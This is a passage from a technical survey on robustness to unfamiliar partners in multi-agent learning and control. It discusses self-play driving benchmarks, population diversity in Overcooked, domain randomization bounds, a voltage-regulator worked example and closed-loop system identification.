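The network learns to drive among all the styles while it learns to produce them, so no second stage is necessary. Afterwards, a developer chooses a style by fixing c. For their aggressive driver, Distelzweig and colleagues set the collision penalty to 0.2 and let the car pass its goal at up to 30 m/s. For their cautious driver, they set the penalty to 3.0 and the speed limit at the goal to 5 m/s.

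This takes much less compute than training a separate network for each style, and it allows an unlimited number of styles. But every style is the best behavior the network could find under some reward of the same form. A tired driver, or one who misjudges distances, may not fit any choice of c. Distelzweig and colleagues also point out that the developer now has to choose the distribution p(c) instead of a single reward. The labels are not entirely reliable either. In some scenes, a car labeled aggressive drove in the wrong lane, and one labeled normal failed to complete a left turn.

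### How much diversity helps

Training with a population of partners greatly improves how well a policy works with unfamiliar ones, but the choice of population method often matters little. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several methods using the same unfamiliar partners. They divided each policy's return by that of a policy trained specifically for that partner, so a score of 1 means the policy did as well as the specialist. In a simulated football exercise, self-play scored 0.20, while FCP and MEP both scored 0.78, HSP 0.80 and TrajeDi 0.81, with overlapping confidence intervals. When people played with the policies in two Overcooked kitchens, self-play came last in both, but the order of the population methods differed between kitchens.

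Wang and colleagues trained with populations of 12, 24 and 36 partners. Larger populations clearly improved results only in kitchens with several recipes, where cooks can coordinate in more ways. All the methods did worse with skilled partners than with mediocre ones, and larger populations helped less with skilled partners. Wang and colleagues suspect that the methods produce too few partners that are both skilled and different from one another.

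Teiletche and colleagues tried to choose the differences between partners more deliberately. Their method, PopGen, prompts a language model to describe distinct styles of play and write a short program for each. Another model checks whether the resulting play fits the description, and the language model revises the program if it does not. The final policy trains with these programs as partners, more often with the difficult ones, as in MEP. The table gives the policy's reward in Overcooked with four test partners not used in training, averaged over five runs.

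| Source of training partners | Average reward | Reward with worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 120.9 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 86.3 | 11.2 |
| Separate self-play runs | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| FCP | 40.5 | 0.0 |
| MEP | 33.8 | 2.3 |

PopGen also had the highest average and worst-case rewards in the other three tasks, but its lead in Overcooked is uncertain. The standard deviation of its worst-case reward across runs was 44.6, which is larger than the mean. CoMeDi did much better than PopGen with the two partners who only served soup. The self-play partners were also weak, since serving soup made up about 0% of the actions of all 20 self-play policies. The test partners were scripts with fixed roles rather than humans, and they probably resemble PopGen's programs more than they resemble neural networks.

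Teiletche and colleagues' experiment on population size avoids most of these problems because it compares PopGen only with itself. They trained with one, two, three, four, six or eight different programs, repeating programs so that there were always eight partners. With one or two programs, the final policy failed completely with at least one test partner in every run. With three or more, the worst-case reward rose sharply, reaching an average of up to 39. Adding the fourth program raised the average reward by 34%, and the average then leveled off.

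The voltage example suggests why such improvements can stop early. Suppose the real neighbors have gains between 0 and 1.2. A controller trained only with an idle neighbor has a gain of 1 and is unstable with the strongest neighbors. If it trains equally with neighbors at 0 and 1.2, its best fixed gain is 0.4. This leaves a deviation 60% as large after each step with either neighbor and is stable with everything in between, though it performs worse with an idle neighbor than a gain of 1 does. Adding neighbors with gains of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 leaves the best gain at 0.4, because the two extremes already determine it.

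### When the most diverse population does worst

Diversity by itself does not guarantee good coordination. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues built a population with an algorithm that searches directly for variety. The algorithm sorts teams of cooks by how many onions and dishes they pick up and how many ingredients they put in the pot, and keeps the best-scoring team for each combination of counts. They then trained one policy with this population and others with four existing populations. The last column below gives the policies' normalized return with unfamiliar partners across six kitchens.

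| Population | Spread of behavior | Variation in skill | Loss when partner changes | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 8.6 | 14.3 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 6.7 | 17.0 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.2 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| FCP | 7.5 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| Search for variety | 10.3 | 4.8 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The population with the widest spread of behavior led to the worst coordination. For the fourth column, Hedayatian and colleagues tested whether the final policy adapts to its partner by replacing the partner halfway through an episode and measuring how much return the team lost. A policy that has adapted to its first partner should lose return after the swap, as the HSP-trained policy did. The policy trained with the most varied population lost none, which suggests that it played in much the same way with every partner.

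Across the five populations, coordination had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the loss after a change of partner and −0.4 with the spread of behavior. With only five populations, random rankings would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The negative correlation depends entirely on one population. Among the other four, the correlation between spread and coordination is +0.2, and HSP has both the widest spread and the best coordination.

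These results are compatible with PopGen's. Teiletche and colleagues added partners made by one method until the population included the main roles in the kitchen, whereas Hedayatian and colleagues compared populations that differed in much more than diversity. The agents in their most varied population all started from one pretrained policy, and the search changed only the last layer of each network. These agents also varied little in skill, while most of the other populations included partners from different stages of training.

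The two groups also measured different kinds of diversity. PopGen's measure compares descriptions of strategies, so a new description often means a new role. Hedayatian and colleagues counted events, so a cook who picks up seven onions differs from one who picks up five, even if both need the same help. More variety of this kind can discourage adaptation if a single compromise policy earns a tolerable reward with every partner. To do better, the final policy would have to infer its partner's type during play, and training has to reward it enough for doing so.

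### Self-play drivers in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether self-play has the same weakness in driving. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, runs on PufferDrive, a simulator fast enough to train a policy for 100 billion steps in about 20 hours on eight GPUs. The scenes come from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. One set has 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic, and another has 1,000 random ones.

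They tested each of five planners in eight kinds of traffic. The self-play planner learned from a reward based only on collisions, driving off the road and reaching the goal. SMART is a neural network that imitates recorded drivers. The IDM planner follows its lane using the standard IDM formula, while PDM compares 15 IDM-based plans and chooses the best. The fifth planner uses PDM's plan if it is acceptable and otherwise tries the self-play policy's eight most likely actions in a short simulation. The eight kinds of traffic were copies of the self-play policy, IDM cars, SMART cars, replayed cars, and reward-conditioned cars that were aggressive, normal, cautious or a mixture of the three.

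A scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on lane keeping and comfort. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the interactive scenes, with the self-play planner's at-fault collisions in the last column.

| Traffic | IDM | PDM | SMART | Self-play | PDM with self-play | Self-play collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
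| Self-play copies | 20.5 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 0.5% |
| Aggressive | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 0.9% |
| Normal | 19.2 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 54.1 | 61.1 | 3.4% |
| Mixture | 16.4 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 3.1% |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 4.6% |
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.0 | 27.7 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 4.0% |
| Cautious | 12.4 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 5.9% |
| Replayed | 12.1 | 20.6 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 41.7 | 21.2% |

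The self-play planner scores 59.5 among its own copies, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among replayed ones. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfits to the neighbors it trained with. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because every planner does better among self-play cars than among IDM cars, so self-play cars may be easier to drive among. The increase is 28% for the self-play planner, 36% for the IDM planner, 21% for PDM and 20% for SMART.

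Collisions are stronger evidence. The self-play planner causes eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among its own copies. The increase is about twofold for PDM and fourfold for SMART, and the IDM planner causes hardly more. The difference is even larger with replayed cars, where PDM's at-fault collision rate rises from 1.7% among IDM cars to 3.1%, while the self-play planner's rises from 4.0% to 21.2%. The self-play planner probably learned to expect other cars to make room, as its copies do, but replayed cars cannot.

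More training did not solve the problem, apparently because more self-play gave the policy more practice with the same kind of neighbor. Distelzweig and colleagues tested checkpoints up to 100 billion steps, and the policy's collision rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times as high as among copies of itself, without steady improvement. A more detailed reward, which included comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap.

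Even so, the self-play planner beats IDM, PDM and SMART in every kind of traffic on the interactive scenes. It reaches its goal in 80% of scenes with IDM cars, compared with 25% for PDM, which cannot change lanes. In random scenes, where driving patiently is usually enough, PDM scores higher than self-play in all eight kinds of traffic. A planner can therefore overfit to its neighbors and still be the best available for difficult scenes. Without changing the training partners, adding PDM's checks reduced the at-fault collision rate among IDM cars from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the rate among replayed cars was still 14.6%.

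The self-play planner has more trouble with cautious neighbors than with aggressive ones, possibly because it trained with a collision penalty of 0.5 and practically no limit on speed at the goal, which is much closer to the aggressive settings than to the cautious ones. SMART shows a similar pattern, with at-fault collisions in 1.7% of scenes among aggressive cars and 15.3% among cautious ones. A developer who added only reckless drivers to a training population would miss the cautious neighbors, which cause these planners the most trouble, except that the self-play planner has even more trouble with replayed cars.

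Caution did not always make the tested car safer either. When Distelzweig and colleagues put the reward-conditioned policy among IDM cars, it collided most often when driving aggressively, but it also collided slightly more often when driving cautiously than when driving normally. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic creates dangerous situations that a more decisive driver would avoid.

PufferDrive has no traffic lights or stop signs, which exist partly to settle who goes first. Each policy therefore has to learn its own conventions at intersections, so the simulator may exaggerate how much conventions differ between policies.

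### Larger scale and a human reference

Gigaflow's supporters can reasonably object that the planner in these tests trained without reward conditioning. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and co-workers trained for ten days, covering 1.6 billion simulated kilometers. Distelzweig and colleagues accept that the method produces robust drivers and recommend it as one answer to the overfitting they found, but object to the resources it requires and the difficulty of choosing p(c).

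Gigaflow's software is not public, so outsiders have to rebuild the method to check it. Distelzweig and colleagues rebuilt the reward conditioning in PufferDrive at a smaller scale, but mainly to create traffic. They tested their conditioned policy only among IDM cars. Testing it in all eight kinds of traffic would show whether training with many driving styles reduces the increase in collisions among unfamiliar neighbors. BehaviorBench therefore shows a weakness of self-play with a single reward, but not how far reward conditioning corrects it.

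Changing the reward weights produced clearly different drivers, but none were as realistic as the recorded drivers or SMART, the imitation policy. On a score that compares simulated with recorded motion, the recordings themselves score 0.80 on the interactive scenes and SMART scores 0.74. The reward-conditioned drivers score between 0.65 and 0.68, about the same as the IDM at 0.67, and the self-play policy with the simple reward scores 0.64.

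Imitation has its own weakness, since SMART left the road in about 5% of interactive scenes and caused collisions in 14% of those with IDM cars. SPACeR combines the two approaches by anchoring self-play to a model of human driving. A common way to write such an anchor is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{human}}\big),$$

where D_KL measures how far the policy's choices depart from those of the human model. With β at zero, this is ordinary self-play. With a very large β, the policy mostly imitates. In between, it can learn from its collisions and still has a reason to prefer human conventions, such as which side to pass on, over private ones that work equally well.

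The anchor is only as good as the human model, which is likely to be least accurate in rare situations such as near-collisions. The anchor also helps only if the neighbors are human. For a voltage regulator, a developer would have to estimate the behavior of the other regulators on the line from measurements and use that as the reference.

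## What is lost when the range of neighbors is widened

A developer who does not know which neighbors a controller will have can train it with a wider range of them. The drawback is *conservatism*, a loss of performance in ordinary conditions in exchange for tolerating unlikely ones. The voltage example shows how large that loss can be.

Suppose the simulator draws the neighbor's gain k₂ uniformly between 0 and b for each episode, and controller 1 minimizes the expected squared deviation one step after a disturbance of 1:

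$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-k_1-k_2)^2\big] = \left(1-k_1-\frac{b}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{b^2}{12}.$$

Controller 1 does not affect the last term, the variance of k₂. The other term is zero at k₁ = 1 − b/2.

| Range of k₂ in training | Best k₁ | Deviation left after one step if the neighbor is absent | Smallest k₂ that stops the pair from settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
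| 0 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.75 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 |

With the widest range, the controller learns to do nothing. Scoring the controller by the total squared deviation over time gives the same gains for any b below 2. At b = 2, the expected total is infinite for every fixed gain.

The loss comes from the change in the average neighbor, not from the width itself. A range of −0.5 to 1.5 is as wide as 0 to 2, but its best k₁ is still 0.5. But a neighbor with a negative gain would push the voltage away from its target, so widening a realistic range mostly adds stronger neighbors and raises the average.

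### Escaping the trade-off with memory

A controller that remembers one step can do much better. It knows its own input and both deviations, so without noise it can solve the equation of the effective plant for the neighbor's gain:

$$k_2 = 1 - \frac{x(1) - u_1(0)}{x(0)}.$$

Suppose the controller starts with the cautious gain of 0 and the neighbor is absent. The deviation stays at 1 for one step, and the controller calculates that k₂ = 0. It then changes its own gain to 1 and removes the deviation in the next step, so the wide range has delayed the correction by one step.

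Noise makes k₂ harder to estimate. If a further disturbance of 0.1 arrives during the first step, the estimate is off by 0.1 divided by the deviation. This error is a tolerable 0.1 when the deviation is 1, but it grows to 1, or half the range, when the deviation is only 0.1. When deviations are small, the controller therefore gets little information about its neighbor and may have to keep its cautious gain until a larger deviation occurs.

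This controller is nonlinear because its estimate involves a division, but even a linear controller with memory can stabilize sets of systems that no fixed gain can. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. In the voltage example, these values correspond to k₂ = −0.1, a neighbor that pushes slightly the wrong way, and k₂ = 2.1, one that overcorrects so strongly that it is unstable alone. No fixed gain stabilizes both, but the rule u(t) = −0.21x(t−1), which responds only to the previous deviation, does. Solving the equation shows that the deviation eventually shrinks by about 15% per step in either case.

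A linear controller with memory fails if it does not know the direction of its own effect. Fujinami and colleagues show this with the system x(t+1) = x(t) + bu(t), where b is either 1.1 or −1.1. No single linear controller can stabilize the system for both values, however long its memory. A neighbor can create this uncertainty, as in the earlier example of two coupled loops, where raising k₂ above 1 reversed the effect of controller 1. A nonlinear controller could make a small change, measure which way the system moves and choose its direction accordingly.

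### Theoretical bounds

Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a policy trained with domain randomization can lose compared with the best policy for the real system. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of M simulated environments. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any single environment is at most MC. This bound covers the real system, which is assumed to be one of the M environments.

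It remains to find a policy with a small C. If the environments differ clearly, Chen and colleagues construct one that first tries informative actions, rules out environments that do not fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Its total loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of the episode length H. If some environments are nearly identical, the bound becomes

$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right),$$

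where D limits the expected time needed to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the loss per step halves when the episode becomes four times as long. The constructed policy depends on memory. Without memory a controller cannot work out which environment it is in, and its loss per step need not shrink at all.

Doubling the number of neighbor types multiplies this bound by about 2.8, but the actual loss may grow much more slowly.

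With a continuous range, no draw matches the real system exactly, so the bound depends on the probability of drawing something close to it. If one draw in a thousand is close enough, the main term is a thousand times larger than if every draw were close enough. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that this probability is exponentially small when many parameters vary. For example, if "close" means within an interval covering a tenth of each parameter's range, the chance of a close draw is one in a thousand with three parameters. With ten neighbors that have three parameters each, it is one in 10³⁰.

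Results in practice are better than this calculation suggests. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters and still obtained a policy that worked on a real arm, probably because many of the parameters hardly affected the task. But the objection still applies to any argument that a very wide range must be safe because it contains the real system.

Hu and colleagues also analyze worst-case training, which minimizes the largest loss over all the simulated systems. Their bound for it also grows with the square root of H, but it does not depend on how often the simulator draws a nearly correct model. The method still requires the real system to be in the simulated set, and its optimization problem is harder to solve. It would not improve the fixed gain in the voltage example either, because the worst neighbors are at the two ends of the range, and balancing them gives k₁ = 1 − b/2 again.

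The theory also has trouble showing that training finds the best policy in the first place. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, study the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem with a linear system and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the input. They prove that policy gradient, which improves a controller by small steps in the direction that reduces its cost, finds the best fixed gain for a set of sampled systems if the systems are similar enough. The permitted difference is at most

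$$\frac{1}{500{,}000\;\tau\;\mathrm{tr}(P)^{11/2}},$$

where τ reflects the strength of the input and tr(P) is the cost of the best controller. Both are at least 1 in their scaling, so k₂ could vary by no more than two millionths in the voltage example.

The proof requires this condition, but it is not a measured limit. For any b below 2, the total squared deviation in the voltage example has a single minimum, which gradient descent can reach from any gain that is stable with every neighbor. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proposes a training method that chooses each step size so that the controller remains stable with all the sampled systems, but it does not guarantee stability with neighbors outside the sample.

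### When the neighbor responds

These results assume that the random quantity is a property of the environment that stays the same throughout an episode, like friction, but a neighbor's policy may change. The memory rule above, which solved the problem with a fixed neighbor, can fail when the neighbor uses it too. Suppose two regulators trained with the widest range both use this rule and start with a gain of 0. After one step, each calculates that the other has a gain of 0 and changes its own to 1, which flips the deviation from 1 to −1. Each then calculates that the other has a gain of 1 and returns to 0. The deviation goes 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and never shrinks, although every estimate was correct when the controller made it.

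The assumption about D also becomes doubtful. Under this assumption, a controller can always recover from its mistakes, including those it makes while finding out which environment it is in. Chen and colleagues show that without it, the loss can grow in proportion to the episode length. For example, a car can find out whether another driver will yield by moving into the gap, but it cannot recover if the driver does not yield and they collide.

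For continuous ranges, Chen and colleagues also assume that systems close to the real one give the policy similar returns. Feedback between controllers can break this assumption. With k₁ = 0.8, the total squared deviation after a disturbance of 1 is 5.3 if k₂ is 1.1, about 50 if k₂ is 1.19, and infinite if k₂ is 1.2. A slightly less patient driver may go first instead of waiting, which can change the outcome just as abruptly.

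Even a very wide range over k₂ does not cover every neighbor, because all the neighbors in it respond immediately and in proportion to the deviation. No value of b makes the range include a regulator that ignores small deviations or waits thirty seconds before acting. The mix of neighbors can also depend on the controller. If drivers learn that a cautious car always gives way, more of them may cut in, and the car will meet more of the aggressive drivers it trained for than the developer expected.

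### Which neighbors to practice with

Widening a range does not always reduce ordinary performance. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, tested this on a simulated spacecraft that must land softly. They varied the strength of its main engine from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Policies trained on the whole range, with every strength equally likely, landed successfully at strengths above 12. They failed with weaker engines, even though strengths of 8 to 11 made up a quarter of the range. Policies trained only on strengths of 8 to 11 did well across the whole range.

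The spacecraft's settings vary in difficulty but, unlike those in the voltage example, don't require incompatible behavior. A policy that can land with a weak engine can evidently land with a strong one too. In the voltage example, a regulator that works perfectly when its neighbor is absent oscillates when the neighbor has a gain of 1. More training with the strong neighbor would only move the compromise closer to the best response to that neighbor.

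Mehta and colleagues' method finds difficult settings automatically. A second learning program suggests settings, and the policy runs both in those and in a reference environment. A classifier then predicts from the resulting motion which environment the policy was in. The program earns reward for settings that the classifier can recognize, because the policy behaves differently there. In the landing task, the program sampled settings almost uniformly for 650,000 steps, concentrated on strong engines until the policy performed well with them, and then moved to weak ones.

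On a simulated arm with eight random parameters (the gains and maximum torques of its joints), uniform sampling gave inconsistent policies. In a puck-pushing task, it made the policy lose skills it had learned earlier. On two real robots, the new method performed better than uniform sampling or about as well, but its main advantage was that its policies varied less.

The method can also concentrate on tasks that nobody could solve. In their first experiments, Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go as low as 6. The method concentrated on engines so weak that landing was almost impossible, and the resulting policies were poor, so they had to narrow the range by hand. A similar search over neighbors might concentrate on drivers who crash into everything, because the learned controller behaves differently around them. The designer would still have to decide which neighbors are plausible.

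Partner experiments give only indirect evidence about ordinary performance. In the Overcooked experiment by Teiletche and colleagues, the average reward leveled off as the number of partner programs grew from four to eight. However, the test partners were all unfamiliar, so the result does not show what the policy lost with its usual partner. Hedayatian and colleagues' most varied population produced a policy that played much the same way with everyone, something like a single compromise gain.

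### Robots that freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described a well-known example of a controller that ends up doing nothing, the *freezing robot problem*. In a dense crowd, a mobile robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though people walk through the same crowd. Suppose two pedestrians are 3 meters apart and the planner allows for either of them drifting sideways at 0.5 meters per second. After three seconds, the areas they might occupy meet, leaving no gap for the planner to aim for.

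Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, so making the predictions narrower, as engineers had already tried, would do little to solve it. Even if a planner could perfectly forecast where each person would walk without the robot there, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that treats pedestrians as unable to react leaves this out. In a 2013 follow-up with 488 runs in a university cafeteria, a planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that did.

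So a controller can freeze for reasons other than too wide a range of neighbors. The regulator that trained with gains from 0 to 2 needs a narrower range or a memory. The robot needs neighbors that react, and more recorded pedestrians would not help it.

The self-play planner collided with replayed cars, which shows that assuming too much cooperation is also dangerous. Hesitating is not always safer, though, as the cautious policy in BehaviorBench showed.

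### Trusting a partner model only partly

A developer often has a fairly good model of the usual neighbor and wants to use it without depending on it completely. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed a method for doing this in poker, the *restricted Nash response*. The program plays its equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the program. With p = 1, the program exploits the model fully but may lose heavily to other opponents, and with p = 0, it ignores the model and plays an equilibrium strategy of ordinary poker. Johanson et al. found that a program could become much harder for other opponents to beat by giving up a little of its winnings against the modeled one.

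The same calculation works for the regulator. Suppose the model says that the neighbor is absent, but the real gain could be anything up to 1.2. Controller 1 minimizes

$$p\,(1-k_1)^2 + (1-p)\max_{0\le k_2\le 1.2}(1-k_1-k_2)^2.$$

When p is at least 0.5, the worst neighbor is the strongest one and the best gain is k₁ = 1.2p − 0.2. When p is smaller, the best gain is 0.4.

| Trust in the model, p | k₁ | Deviation left if the neighbor is absent | Deviation left with the worst neighbor |
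|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 12% | 108% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 120% |

When p is above about 0.83, the pair is unstable with the strongest neighbor, so 90% trust is too much. The designer can see from the table what is lost with each choice, which is harder when the range is chosen by intuition.

Assuming a worst-case opponent makes sense in two-player poker because one player's loss is the other's gain. Other drivers do not want a collision, and a car that prepares for drivers who do will barely move. Outside zero-sum games like poker, the result therefore depends heavily on the limit placed on the adversary, here 1.2. The designer also has to choose p, which requires some idea of how often the model is wrong.

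### Choosing the range

Data about the real system can show how wide the range needs to be. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of designing a controller after N experiments on an unknown linear system. The first is to design it for the single best estimate of the system, as if that estimate were correct. The second, robust control, is to design it for the worst system in a *confidence region*, the set of parameter values reasonably compatible with the data. The third, domain randomization, is to design it for the best average performance over that region, with every point equally likely, so the range shrinks as data accumulate.

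With enough data, the loss from domain randomization falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data. This is the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant factor, and designing for the single estimate achieves it too. The bound for robust control also falls with 1/N but can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. The analysis includes a further term for the loss from extra spread, which is the variance of the sampled parameters multiplied by how sensitive performance is to errors in them. A wide range therefore adds little loss for a parameter that hardly affects which controller is best.

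Relying on a single estimate can be dangerous when data are scarce. In one example, the state x is multiplied by 1.05 at each step without control, and control effort is heavily penalized. A controller designed for an estimated multiplier of 1.01 has a gain of 0.042, which is too weak to stabilize the true system. Designing for 1.8 gives a controller that is stable for every multiplier from 0.3 to 1.8, but by the example's cost formula, its cost on the true system would be about 14 times that of the best controller. Designing for 1.1 would raise the cost only 29% above the best. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from preparing for values that even rough data could rule out.

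Fujinami and colleagues also simulated a system with three state variables, using 500 random seeds. Both domain randomization and robust control stabilized it with fewer experiments than the single estimate needed. As data accumulated, domain randomization caught up with the single estimate, while robust control improved more slowly. The researchers could not prove domain randomization's early advantage and left open what happens when the true system does not fit the model at all.

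A range fitted to a neighbor's controller also goes out of date when that controller changes. If data place k₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, the best k₁ is 0.7, which leaves at most 10% of a disturbance after one step. If the neighbor's owner later raises k₂ to 1.4, the pair becomes unstable. The developer could include that stronger neighbor in one of every ten training episodes. The best k₁ for the first step would then be 0.59, which leaves 11% of the disturbance when k₂ is 0.3 and is barely stable when k₂ is 1.4.

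A *curriculum* starts with an easier training problem and makes it harder in stages. It can help training succeed, but does not change which policy is best for the final range. For a final range of 0 to 2, that policy is a fixed gain of 0, whatever the earlier stages were. A curriculum can also set the final range if it stops widening the range when performance drops too far, as in OpenAI's Rubik's cube project. A rule that stopped once half the disturbance remained with an absent neighbor would stop at b = 1.

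Fujinami and colleagues (2026) instead use a curriculum that lengthens the controller's memory. Training first gives little weight to the distant future, so that even an unstable system has a finite cost, and then gradually raises that weight. When progress stalls, the program adds one more past state to the controller's inputs and starts again. For ten simulated pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5, the cost fell substantially only once the controller used the five most recent states. No general procedure can determine the necessary length in advance for three or more systems. More flexible memory can also perform worse. On another pair of systems, a more general type of controller reached a cost of 21.8, compared with 5.1 for the simpler type, because it was harder to train.

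Adaptive policies, described in a later section, keep the range wide and use memory to avoid a permanent compromise. The table compares them with fixed gains in the voltage example, without noise. Each number is the total squared deviation after a disturbance of 1, and the lowest possible total is 1.

| Controller | Neighbor absent | k₂ = 0.3 | k₂ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range, fixed gain of 0 | infinite | 1.96 | 1.19 |
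| Fitted range, fixed gain of 0.7 | 1.10 | 1.00 | infinite |
| Fitted range plus the strong neighbor, fixed gain of 0.59 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 50 |
| Starts at 0, then adapts | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| Starts at 0.7, then adapts | 1.09 | 1.00 | 2.21 |

The last controller performs best with the usual neighbor and still works with the other two. It needs the data behind the 0.7 estimate and the ability to handle neighbors outside the fitted range. A learned policy would have to acquire that ability by training with such neighbors. These numbers no longer hold if the neighbor also adapts.

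## Identifying a system that already contains other controllers

The adaptive controller in the voltage example calculated its neighbor's gain from one noise-free step. Real measurements contain noise, and many come from systems that are running under control. Operators seldom want to switch a controller off for an experiment, because a drone would crash and a power line might exceed its voltage limits. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) adds that living organisms regulate themselves, so their feedback is often impossible to remove.

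Estimating a system from such data is called *closed-loop identification*. It is harder than the least-squares fit described in the first section because the controller sets the system's input based on the output, so noise in the output also affects the input.

### How feedback biases a fit

A thermostat turns the heating up when a room is cold, so its records show a lot of heating on days when the room is below the target temperature and little when it is above. Someone who used these records to model room temperature as a function of heating, without accounting for the weather, could conclude that heating cools the room.

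Let u be the heating, y the room's deviation from its target, g the warming per unit of heating, and v the deviation the weather would cause by itself. The thermostat has a gain of k, and an engineer adds a random test signal r, called the *excitation*, to its output:

$$y = gu + v, \qquad u = r - ky.$$

Solving these equations gives

$$u = \frac{r - kv}{1 + gk}, \qquad y = \frac{gr + v}{1 + gk}.$$

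The *direct method* fits y to u and ignores the thermostat. If r and v are independent, average zero and have variances R and V, the least-squares estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[yu]}{\mathbb{E}[u^2]} = \frac{gR - kV}{R + k^2V}.$$

For a true g of 1 and a k of 2, the results are as follows.

| Variance of the excitation relative to the weather, R/V | Estimated effect of heating |
|---|---|
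| 0 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

Without excitation, the estimate is −1/k, the negative inverse of the controller's gain. The thermostat adds two units of heat for each degree below the target, so the recorded temperature is half a degree below the target for each unit of heat. The fit recovers only the inverse of the thermostat's rule and contains no information about the room. A longer recording would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

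*On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) gives the same formula for systems with dynamics, applied separately at each frequency. A fit can therefore be accurate at frequencies where the excitation is strong and wrong at others. More elaborate regressions can have the same problem. *Regression Techniques for Subspace-Based Black-Box State-Space System Identification* (Mercère, 2013) notes that the usual subspace methods, which estimate a system's internal state and then fit its equations by regression, are biased in closed loop unless engineers modify them.

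Stronger excitation reduces the bias but disturbs the system. In a simulation by Boroujeni and colleagues, a controller steered a robot toward a target while a random force pushed on it. When the standard deviation of this force was raised from 10 to 50, their best model explained 98% of the robot's motion, up from 94%. The stronger force also pushed the robot well off its intended path, and few operators would accept a similar disturbance on a road or a power line.

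### Removing the engineer's own controller

The voltage example shows how the main methods differ. Suppose an old controller with a gain of 0.2 shares the line with a neighbor whose gain k₂ is 0.6, and an engineer adds excitation r to the old controller's output:

$$x(t+1) = 0.4\,x(t) + u_1(t) + d(t), \qquad u_1(t) = -0.2\,x(t) + r(t).$$

The engineer wants to estimate two unknowns, the 0.4 and the effect of u₁, which is 1. The figures are again calculated, assuming a very long recording.

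The direct method fits x(t+1) to x(t) and u₁(t). If the disturbances are independent from step to step, it gives the correct values, because d(t) arrives after the controller has chosen u₁(t). But if half of each disturbance persists into the next step, as might happen when a cloud passes over a solar farm, and r and d are equally strong, the method gives 0.64 instead of 0.4. It would be correct if the engineer also modeled how the disturbances persist. Boroujeni and colleagues explain that the direct method requires no knowledge of the controller but does require an accurate noise model, and that real disturbances are often too complex to model accurately.

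The *indirect method* uses r and x instead of u₁. The engineer measures the average response of x to a test pulse of size 1 in r, which is 1 after one step, 0.2 after two and 0.04 after three. The disturbances don't change this average, however long they persist, because they are unrelated to r. The whole loop therefore multiplies x by 0.2 per step. The old controller subtracts 0.2 times x at each step, so without it the factor would be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. This correction requires knowing the controller exactly, and Evers and colleagues point out that such knowledge is often unavailable. If the engineer's records wrongly listed the controller's gain as 0.5, the estimate would be 0.7.

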